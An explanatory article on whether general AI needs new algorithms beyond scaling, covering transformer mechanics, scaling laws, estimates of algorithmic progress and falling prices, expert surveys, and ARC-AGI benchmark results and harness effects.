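# Does general intelligence need new algorithms beyond scaling? Hierarchical reinforcement learning, reasoning, multimodality and the future of the transformer

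## What would count as a breakthrough beyond scaling?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do about as wide a range of tasks as people can. Researchers have no agreed test for it. Most progress in AI since 2018 has come from scaling, which means improving a model by using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), more data or more computing power while leaving the method largely unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether scaling will lead to AGI or whether someone will first have to invent a new algorithm.

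Every five years, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the November 2026 panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but thinks that good new data is running out and that the computing behind the largest models has become too expensive. It expects the next gains to come from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. Whether any of these would be a breakthrough depends on what the present method already includes.

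### One sentence through a transformer

Most language models are transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. To process the unfinished sentence "Maria put the milk back in the", software first splits it into about seven tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and keeps track of the token's position. Both occurrences of "the" start with the same vector.

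Attention is the step that lets each token draw on earlier ones. From every vector the network computes three shorter vectors, which engineers call the query, the key and the value. To update the final "the", the network compares that token's query with the key of every token so far, itself included, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

weight = softmax(q · k / √d)

Here q · k is the dot product of the query and a key, d is the length of those vectors, and softmax is a function that converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The network then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. If "milk" gets a weight of 0.5, for example, half of what flows into the last position comes from "milk". Each layer runs many such comparisons in parallel, each with its own parameters, and then a small network processes each position separately. Large models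 stack dozens of layers, sometimes more than a hundred, and by the last layer the vector that began as "the" holds information about what is likely to follow.

The last step gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, so "fridge" might get 0.6 and "bag" 0.02. The software picks a token, adds it to the sentence and repeats the process for the next one. Since the number of layers is fixed, an ordinary transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for an easy token as for a hard one. It can do more computation on a hard question only by writing more tokens before it answers.

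### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and frozen weights

The parameters start as random numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens of existing text through the network and compares each prediction with the actual next token. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right token. If the right token is "fridge" and its probability was 0.2, the penalty is 1.61. At 0.4 it would be 0.92. An algorithm called gradient descent adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody enters facts about milk, so the network encodes information about it only because doing so lowered the penalty.

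Developers then train the model further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning (RL), which is learning by trial and error from a reward signal. For example, a robot might be in a corridor of four squares, with a charger on the fourth. The robot is the agent. The square it stands on is the state, a step left or right is an action, and the reward is 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for anything else. Its policy is its rule for choosing the next action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), like other textbooks, writes state, action, reward and policy as s, a, r and π, and adds a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the policy is always to step right, the third square is worth 1, the second 0.9 and the first 0.81. The robot wanders at first, but each time it reaches the charger, the learning algorithm makes the steps that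 led there more likely. Eventually the robot goes straight to the charger without ever having been shown the way.

The same terms apply to a language model. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the network is the policy. The reward might be 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. This kind of training produced reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

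Then the developer usually freezes the weights (the parameters). A user can put new facts into the prompt, and the harness (the software around the model that gives it tools and memory) can save notes for later, but neither changes the weights. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, says one could argue that such models do not learn at all in the sense that animals do. It compares the 50 hours of supervised driving its writer did before taking a driving test with the more than 200 million miles that the software in Waymo's robotaxis has covered on real roads, plus billions in simulation.

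### Four things a breakthrough could change

A new algorithm could alter any of four parts of this procedure, alone or together.

| What could change | In a plain pretrained transformer | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Attention layers, in which each token draws on all earlier ones | Layers that squeeze the past into a memory of fixed size |
| Training objective | Predict the next token | Earn a reward for a correct result, or predict an abstract summary of what comes next |
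| Source of data or experience | Material that people have already produced | The system's own attempts, in software, in simulation or in the physical world |
| Computation while answering | One pass through the layers for each token | A long chain of thought, repeated passes through some layers, or many attempts with a check on each |

Reasoning models differ from their predecessors in every row except the first, but informed people disagree about whether that is a breakthrough or more scaling. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts it as part of today's paradigm, which the paper describes as pretraining a large model and then adding post-training, test-time scaling (extra computation per answer) and scaffolding (the harness). Under that definition, only a sharp departure from the whole package would be a paradigm shift. The AI100 panel instead lists more time to reason among the things that come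 after scaling. A workable test is whether the older method, given more data and computing power, would have produced the same result at an affordable price. If not, the change was more than scaling, even if it is now considered routine.

The table also helps to separate two claims that people often confuse. "Transformers are a dead end" is a claim about the first row, while "scaling is not enough" is a claim about the whole recipe, and someone can hold either without the other. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has bet that researchers will find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, the design it displaced. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, reads the remark as a retreat. It need not be, since someone could expect a better architecture and still think that transformers would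 eventually reach general intelligence at greater cost, or that the new design will itself need scaling. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the opposite case. He told the news agency AFP that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) will not lead to human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. Yet V-JEPA 2, the video model that Meta built on his ideas, consists of transformer layers. LeCun mainly wants to replace the objective and the data.

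Saying that scaling is "not enough" can mean either that it will stop delivering gains or that those gains, even if they continue, won't add up to general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes these two possibilities. The AI100 panel's worries about data and cost concern the first, though the news site Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. LeCun's objection concerns the second, so cheaper chips and new text would not answer it.

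### Which general intelligence?

The answer also depends on how AGI is defined. One of the more exact definitions comes from a panel survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running the system may cost at most five times the equivalent human labor. The definition doesn't require robotics and sets no conditions on how the system acquires its skill, so a frozen model trained on every profession in advance could pass. A system that reached the required skill through sheer computing power could still fail if it cost too much to run.

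In May 2026, LeCun argued that a system shows real intelligence when it solves new problems without prior training, and that accumulated knowledge and skills don't prove it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). François Chollet, who designed a well-known series of puzzle tests for AI, likewise defines intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills. On this view, a model that knows every profession but has stopped learning might not be intelligent, and scaling up its training data would only hide the defect.

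If AGI is defined loosely enough, it may already exist, in which case reaching it needs no breakthrough. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists, but R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) notes that his definition required only an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used a stronger definition covering almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer, and estimated in the same period that the company was "70 to 80%" of the way there. In 2023 the Google researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, a passage that *Position* (2026) quotes as an example of confidence in single large models. Norvig also sat on the 2026 AI100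 panel. That is consistent with his earlier view, because a person can think the essential parts exist and still expect the next advances to come from better algorithms.

Standards also change over time. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He now thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs. Standards change partly because people raise them once models meet them, and partly because people have discovered that abilities found together in humans, such as solving hard mathematics and learning a new job, can exist separately in machines.

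### Four positions

People who think scaling with steady refinement is enough generally expect many modest improvements to the architecture and training, none of which breaks with the current paradigm. Brockman is one of them, and he expects AGI within a couple of years, though with uneven abilities.

A second group would keep the network and change how it learns. Vinyals's complaint about experience fits this view, as does the claim by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the age of scaling has given way to an "age of research again, just with big computers". This group usually wants models that keep updating their weights after training and need far less practice than today's models do.

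LeCun and others propose replacing language models with world models, which predict how a situation will change, often in response to an action. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed description of what comes next and leaves out irrelevant detail such as individual pixels. An agent with a good world model could try out actions in simulation before committing to one. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is trying to build such systems.

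The remaining camp wants to add symbolic parts, meaning explicit rules and logic that a program can check step by step. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, has long argued for this. In *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi of IBM describes to Brodsky one version in which a language model proposes an answer and a symbolic component checks whether it makes logical sense. This approach overlaps with the scaling camp's, because a harness can already pass a model's work to a calculator or proof checker. The two camps disagree about whether such tools can stay outside the network or have to be part of the system's own reasoning.

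### What researchers expect

The figure that skeptics of scaling cite most comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey of the AAAI community drew 475 respondents. It was part of a study of the future of AI research that a panel of 24 researchers under Rossi, then the association's president, carried out between summer 2024 and spring 2025. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) cite the same figure in their review of such surveys in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

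The 76% is a large majority, but it may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning, and 31% (about 147 people) took those on robots and other embodied AI. The mix of respondents probably matters too, since two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a path through incremental improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that call for conceptual breakthroughs. Those interviews were about automating AI research, a narrower goal than AGI, but the same split is to be expected here. Company researchers know more about unpublished results, and they also have more reason to be optimistic.

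The word "current" is a bigger problem. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only in September 2024, and AAAI's chapter on reasoning still describes "large reasoning models" as a line of research that might fix the weaknesses of language models. A respondent who answered "unlikely" may have been thinking of pretraining alone. By the end of 2026, current approaches routinely include RL on long chains of thought, and the 2025 answers don't show how many of the 76% would also consider those unlikely to succeed. Doubts about scaling also don't imply support for any particular alternative. Fortune wrote that the survey appeared to back LeCun, which is fair regarding his doubts about scaling, but the survey doesn't support his case for world models. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would need symbolic techniques for at least half of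 the system, and LeCun's program is not symbolic.

Newer surveys have asked related questions. The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists under the strict definition above, with 2050 as the median year if it happens. These forecasts concern timing, and they are about as consistent with slow progress through scaling as with a long wait for a new idea. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 experts how concentrated the most advanced AI will be in 2035, and 46% expect it to stay with a few actors while 54% expect it to spread to dozens. The council suspects that the first group believes in scaling, which keeps development expensive, and the second in breakthroughs that make it cheap, but this is an inference from a question about concentration.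 The AI100 panel addressed scaling directly, but it had only 12 members, and its chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, had also sat on AAAI's panel, so its view is not fully independent confirmation.

Experts' past guesses about method are a further reason for caution. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey run in 2012 and 2013 and reposted online much later, let respondents tick any number of approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science got 47.9%, artificial neural networks 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. The last three drove the following decade's progress, but fewer than half of respondents picked each one. Methods "currently completely unknown" got 32.5%. The transformer was still at least four years away. If it does lead to general intelligence, both the respondents who ticked unknown methods and those who ticked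 neural networks will have some claim to have been right.

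## How much of the progress so far came from scale, and how much from new algorithms?

Training runs grew enormously between 2012 and 2023, while researchers also changed nearly every part of the method. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know how scale affects performance when the method is fixed, and how much computing power each change in method saved.

### What scale does on its own

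In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average of the penalty −ln p over many tokens. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite text, because language is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure what comes after "Maria put the milk back in the". A/N^a is the extra loss from too small a network, and B/D^b is the extra loss from too little text. The exponents a and b set how fast those two terms shrink as N and D grow.

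Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a plot and found that Hoffmann's published constants fitted them badly. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658, and they imply that a developer should use about 20 tokens for each parameter. Computing power for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a network ten times larger with ten times the text costs a hundred times as much:

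| Parameters | Tokens | Relative computing power | A/N^a | B/D^b | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.878 |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.40, the next by 0.18 and the last by 0.08. The geometric mean of the probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from 8% to 12%, then 14%, then 15%, and no amount of scaling would raise it above about 16%. The bottom two rows are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they lie well beyond the models used for the fit, which had at most about 16 billion parameters.

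The formula predicts text loss, not ability. Most tokens in a sample have nothing to do with whether a model can prove a theorem, and a small drop in average loss can hide a large improvement on the few tokens that decide whether an answer is right. Loss and ability can even move in opposite directions. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han trained small models with recipes from different years. One recipe, NeoX, predicted text better than the recipe for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, but did worse on a set of ten question-answering tests at the largest training budget, though noise in the tests may explain this.

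### Measuring algorithms by the computing power they save

Algorithmic improvements have no natural unit, so researchers measure them by how much computing power they save. If the old method needed three units of computing power to reach some level of performance and a new one needs one, the gain is 3×. Repeating the comparison year after year, at the same level of performance, gives a rate of algorithmic progress.

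*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to compare the contributions of scale and algorithms. It estimated that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, and that growth in computing power had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had. The 8-month figure was standard for a while, but Anson Ho has since become one of its critics. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho points out that the model falsely assumed every lab had equally good software at any given date, and that by another researcher's calculation the true rate of algorithmic progress might be as much as nine times slower.

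The 2024 estimate implied a total gain of about 22,000× from algorithms, while computing power grew ten-millionfold. Measured in orders of magnitude, scale accounts for a little over 60% of the combined progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild the 22,000× from its parts using ablations, in which the experimenter removes or swaps one component, retrains the model and measures the difference. On a small transformer, they tested activation functions, position encodings, normalization, learning-rate schedules and optimizers. Most changes gave less than 2×. All the tested changes combined gave 7.9×, including the move to the transformer from the older LSTM (a network that reads one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward). Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7×, so the improvements partly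 overlap.

That left most of the 22,000× unexplained. The team found much of it by varying the scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers is worth 352×. Another 3.7× comes from what the paper calls Chinchilla rebalancing, after Hoffmann's model. OpenAI researchers had advised developers in 2020 to put most extra computing power into bigger networks, but Hoffmann's team showed that they should increase the amount of training text just as fast. All the other changes contribute only 2.6×, bringing the total to about 3,360×. Since the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the total is by logarithms, which gives the transformer 72%, the rebalancing about 16%, and everything else 12%.

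The ranking of the algorithmic changes is more believable than the estimates of their size. The largest models in these experiments had under 30 million parameters, and Ho objects that the LSTM results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of computing power to reach the frontier. LSTMs might also do better with more tuning, since the field spent years learning to scale transformers well and nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs. Even so, the extrapolation would have to be badly wrong for the dozens of small refinements to matter more than the one big change.

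### Why the line blurs

If a developer trains the same transformer design at two sizes and compares each with an LSTM, the larger run shows a larger algorithmic gain, even though the design hasn't changed. Gundlach and colleagues work through an example with mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. As budgets grow, the efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant 2× relative to ordinary transformers, so the second comparison shows no progress.

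The gains from scale also depended on the transformer, without which the extra chips would have improved models much less. Compute budgets for notable models grew about 4.1× a year, so closing a 352-fold gap with hardware alone would have taken at least four more years, and the transformer would have pulled further ahead in that time. The transformer was a breakthrough if that means something the older method could not have matched at an affordable price, but most of its value appeared only when people scaled it up. Any percentage split between scale and algorithms therefore depends partly on how one chooses to count the gains that required both.

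Beren, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for gains not explained by computing power, because much of it is better training text. Patel and Han tested this by combining each year's public training recipe, from 2019 to 2025, with each year's public text collection. Better data gave a 12× gain and better recipes 3.7×. Their results don't conflict with Gundlach's, because their series starts with GPT-2, already a transformer, and so leaves out the move to the transformer, the largest item in Gundlach's account. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the work on models, since much of it went into making huge training runs possible. They suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large networks, which have room for mediocre material.

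Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, is less convinced that better data explains the gains. He looked at a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible on fixed data, and at modern replications of GPT-2 itself. The replications need far less training, but Gundlach attributes only 2–4× of the reduction to higher-quality text. He attributes the rest to using the text better, for example by not running the same pages through the network a dozen times.

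The yearly rates that come out of all this differ widely:

| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Published models, by text loss | About 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Gains rebuilt from experiments and extrapolated to large budgets | About 2.1× |
| Gundlach | 2019–2026 | GPT-2-sized models with fixed data | About 1.6× |
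| Dwarkesh Podcast | 2019–2025 | Small models, recipe and data together | About 1.6× |

At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, estimates how fast the minimum training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Catching up can be easier than leading because a latecomer can train on a stronger model's output (distillation). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute, not counting the teacher's. But Ho notes that some studies find very fast rates even after trying to exclude distilled models. Ho's own guess for all training, including RL, is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×.

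### The 13-fold fall in price

A better-known figure is for the price of using models rather than the computing power needed to train them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of a report by the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, a reasoning model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

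The 13-fold annual figure includes cheaper chips, thinner profit margins and competition as well as better algorithms. Prices fall at a rate of 75× a year when a score is new and 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this may be because the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes two other limitations acknowledged in the report: developers may train models for the tests, and real customers don't switch to the cheapest model every week.

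Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes behind such a figure. They found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To exclude profit margins, they looked only at models with downloadable weights, which anyone can host, and then divided by the fall in hardware prices. That left about 3× a year for algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were bigger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending per question.

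### Did pretraining hit a wall?

By late 2024 many people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall, and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, became their main example. It was the company's largest model yet, but it improved only modestly on GPT-4o for the price, and OpenAI's smaller reasoning models easily beat it at competition mathematics.

The scaling law itself could explain why GPT-4.5 disappointed. Starting from the 100-billion-parameter model in the table above, using ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by less than 0.05. A model can therefore match the law's prediction exactly and still disappoint the people who paid for it. GPT-4.5 is good evidence that more pretraining had become a worse investment than the alternatives, but weak evidence that the law had stopped holding.

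GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI concentrated on training a smaller model further after pretraining. Developers were putting more into RL and longer chains of thought. AI progress as a whole did not stall, whatever happened to pretraining. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, on which the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models that don't reason. Globaia, a site that charts the index, shows it rising from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

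Reasoning is also hard to classify as scale or as an algorithm. Epoch researchers estimated in 2025 that the switch to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and on some benchmarks as much as the transformer, though each answer costs more. The philosopher Toby Ord sees that cost as a lasting burden, because a developer pays for training once but users pay for a long chain of thought every time. Epoch accepts this logic but disputes the assumption that the cost will stay high, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026).

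Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, complained that labs were using RL to add skills one at a time, with a supply chain of companies building practice environments for web browsers and Excel. A system close to a human-like learner wouldn't need that. Rising benchmark scores don't refute this complaint, which is about generality, but they do suggest that RL isn't merely a way of spending more per question. In their price study, Gundlach and colleagues found that gains on competition mathematics and software engineering depended much less on higher spending per answer than gains on GPQA Diamond did, and they suggest that RL may be the reason.

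By September 2026 Patel thought RL had produced so many of the previous two years' gains that the pace of pretraining alone was no longer the most important question. Pretraining continues, but Patel and Han write that leading developers now train smaller networks on up to 100 times more text than Hoffmann's rule would advise, because smaller networks are cheaper to run during RL and in use. Nobody outside the companies can say how much another dollar spent on RL improves a model, since, as Ho notes, too little public data exists to work out a trend. The companies are still spending heavily on scale. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, although that covers serving customers as well as research.

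### The bitter lesson and the reply to it

In his short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computing power, above all search and learning, had beaten methods built on researchers' own knowledge of a subject. Chess programs that searched deeply beat programs full of grandmasters' concepts, and general methods also won in speech recognition and computer vision. People who expect scaling to reach general intelligence often cite the essay. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress".

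The usual reply to Sutton's argument is that the transformer was an invention, and that spending more money on LSTMs would never have produced it. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, which built on the discoveries of the first. The reply is right, but it only refutes the crude claim that algorithms don't matter, which Sutton never made. His essay is about which algorithms last, and the transformer is the kind he favors, because its lead over the LSTM seems to widen as computing power increases.

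This makes the next such invention hard to recognize. In the small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage at the easier target was about 8×, a useful gain but not an obvious sign that an industry would be built on it. They point out that a better algorithm might even do worse than today's methods at small scale and overtake them only in a training run that few organizations can afford.

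## Which predicted limits of language models have fallen, and which still stand?

Critics of scaling have named many things that language models would never do, but few proposed a test. François Chollet was an exception. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, and he has since released two harder versions as AI systems caught up.

### Chollet's definition and his tests

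Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. By this measure, a child who plays passable chess after twenty games is more intelligent than a program that needs ten million games to play well. The measure accounts for built-in knowledge as well as experience, and it covers a range of tasks the system could not prepare for. A high score therefore means little unless the tester knows how much the system practiced on similar tasks. ARC Prize, the nonprofit he co-founded to run the tests, similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

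This explains his hostility to the industry's focus on language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Chollet said this in 2024, a few months before the first reasoning model, complaining that language models had drawn attention away from other ideas and that labs had stopped publishing. Nobody can check how much progress other research would have made, but his underlying prediction, that language models would keep failing at unfamiliar tasks, is easier to check.

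Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 test, as two to six pairs of grids, with at most 30 by 30 cells per grid and ten colors. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by deleting everything except the largest shape. The solver has to infer the rule, which differs from puzzle to puzzle, and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but makes the rules harder, though *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people without training could solve all of its tasks.

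Language models without long reasoning did badly on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) said, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, OpenAI later disclosed that it had trained this early o3 on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The 100 scored tasks were private, so o3 can't have memorized the answers, but practice with the format may have helped.

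AI systems beat ARC-AGI-2 less than two years after its release. The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the benchmark's private tasks. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, and on December 4, 2026 ARC Prize announced that four contest teams had passed 85%, the threshold for its grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, using open-source AI and no internet connection, according to the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

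ARC Prize (2025) called reasoning systems a new technology "on par with the invention of LLMs". If so, Chollet's prediction held for scaling alone, because four years of larger models raised the score by about five points and a change in training then raised it by seventy. The jump is good evidence that something beyond bigger pretraining was necessary, but it does little to show that language models were a detour, since the labs achieved it by training language models further.

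### ARC-AGI-3 and the nine months it took

The third version, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces static puzzles with turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colors and a list of legal actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. To make progress, the player has to try actions, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to get there.

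Scores depend on how many actions the player needs, and thinking between actions is free. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If the AI needs 100, it scores 1%. At launch, the human baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players, so 100% is well above ordinary human performance. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%, the score for finishing every level in about 1.44 times the baseline number of actions.

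Every leading model scored below 1% in March. The rest of the year went like this:

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
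| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports the results ARC Prize released on December 4. The contest for small teams ran separately from the testing of commercial models and ended with Tufa Labs at 72.56%. Nobody has yet claimed its $700,000 grand prize.

The 7.8% puzzled OpenAI because the same model had recently proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old open problem in mathematics. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders traced much of the trouble to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also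 dropped the oldest messages.

Bigio and Sanders changed both settings. They kept the reasoning from turn to turn, and they used compaction, which means summarizing old material when the context fills up instead of cutting it off. On the public games the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. (The 7.8% comes from a different, semi-private set of games, so it is the wrong starting point for the tripling.)

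### Where the limit lay

ARC Prize used both arrangements when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while its Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* breaks down the scores by reasoning effort. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to "none". With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort, so thinking harder about each move did not make up for losing track of earlier ones.

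So by September the main obstacle was memory between moves. The adapter contains no information about the games and preserves only the model's own work. That also casts doubt on some earlier explanations of low scores. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's study of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which attributed their scores of under 1% to faulty reasoning. Some of those failures may have occurred because the test settings didn't preserve the models' earlier work, although Astra is a much stronger model and better settings would not have taken GPT-5.5 to 99%.

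ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to cope with it and that it gives every company's model the same conditions. Knowing what to write down is a skill, but the human testers kept their memories from one move to the next, and a person who forgot every plan after each move would play badly too. The standard harness seems fairer for comparing models with each other, and the adapter seems fairer for comparing them with people.

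Chollet himself uses a different rule, accepting general-purpose settings that the provider offers to all its customers but rejecting any harness built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He worries about such harnesses because the intelligence behind a score can be mostly their builders'. In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew, but 0% on one they didn't.

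A harness called Schema is harder to classify. It has the model write a program describing how each game works, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model's weights. The team reran low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which inflates the score somewhat, but not by eighty points. Schema's procedure for building and checking a model of the world is a real addition to the method, and it was supplied by people.

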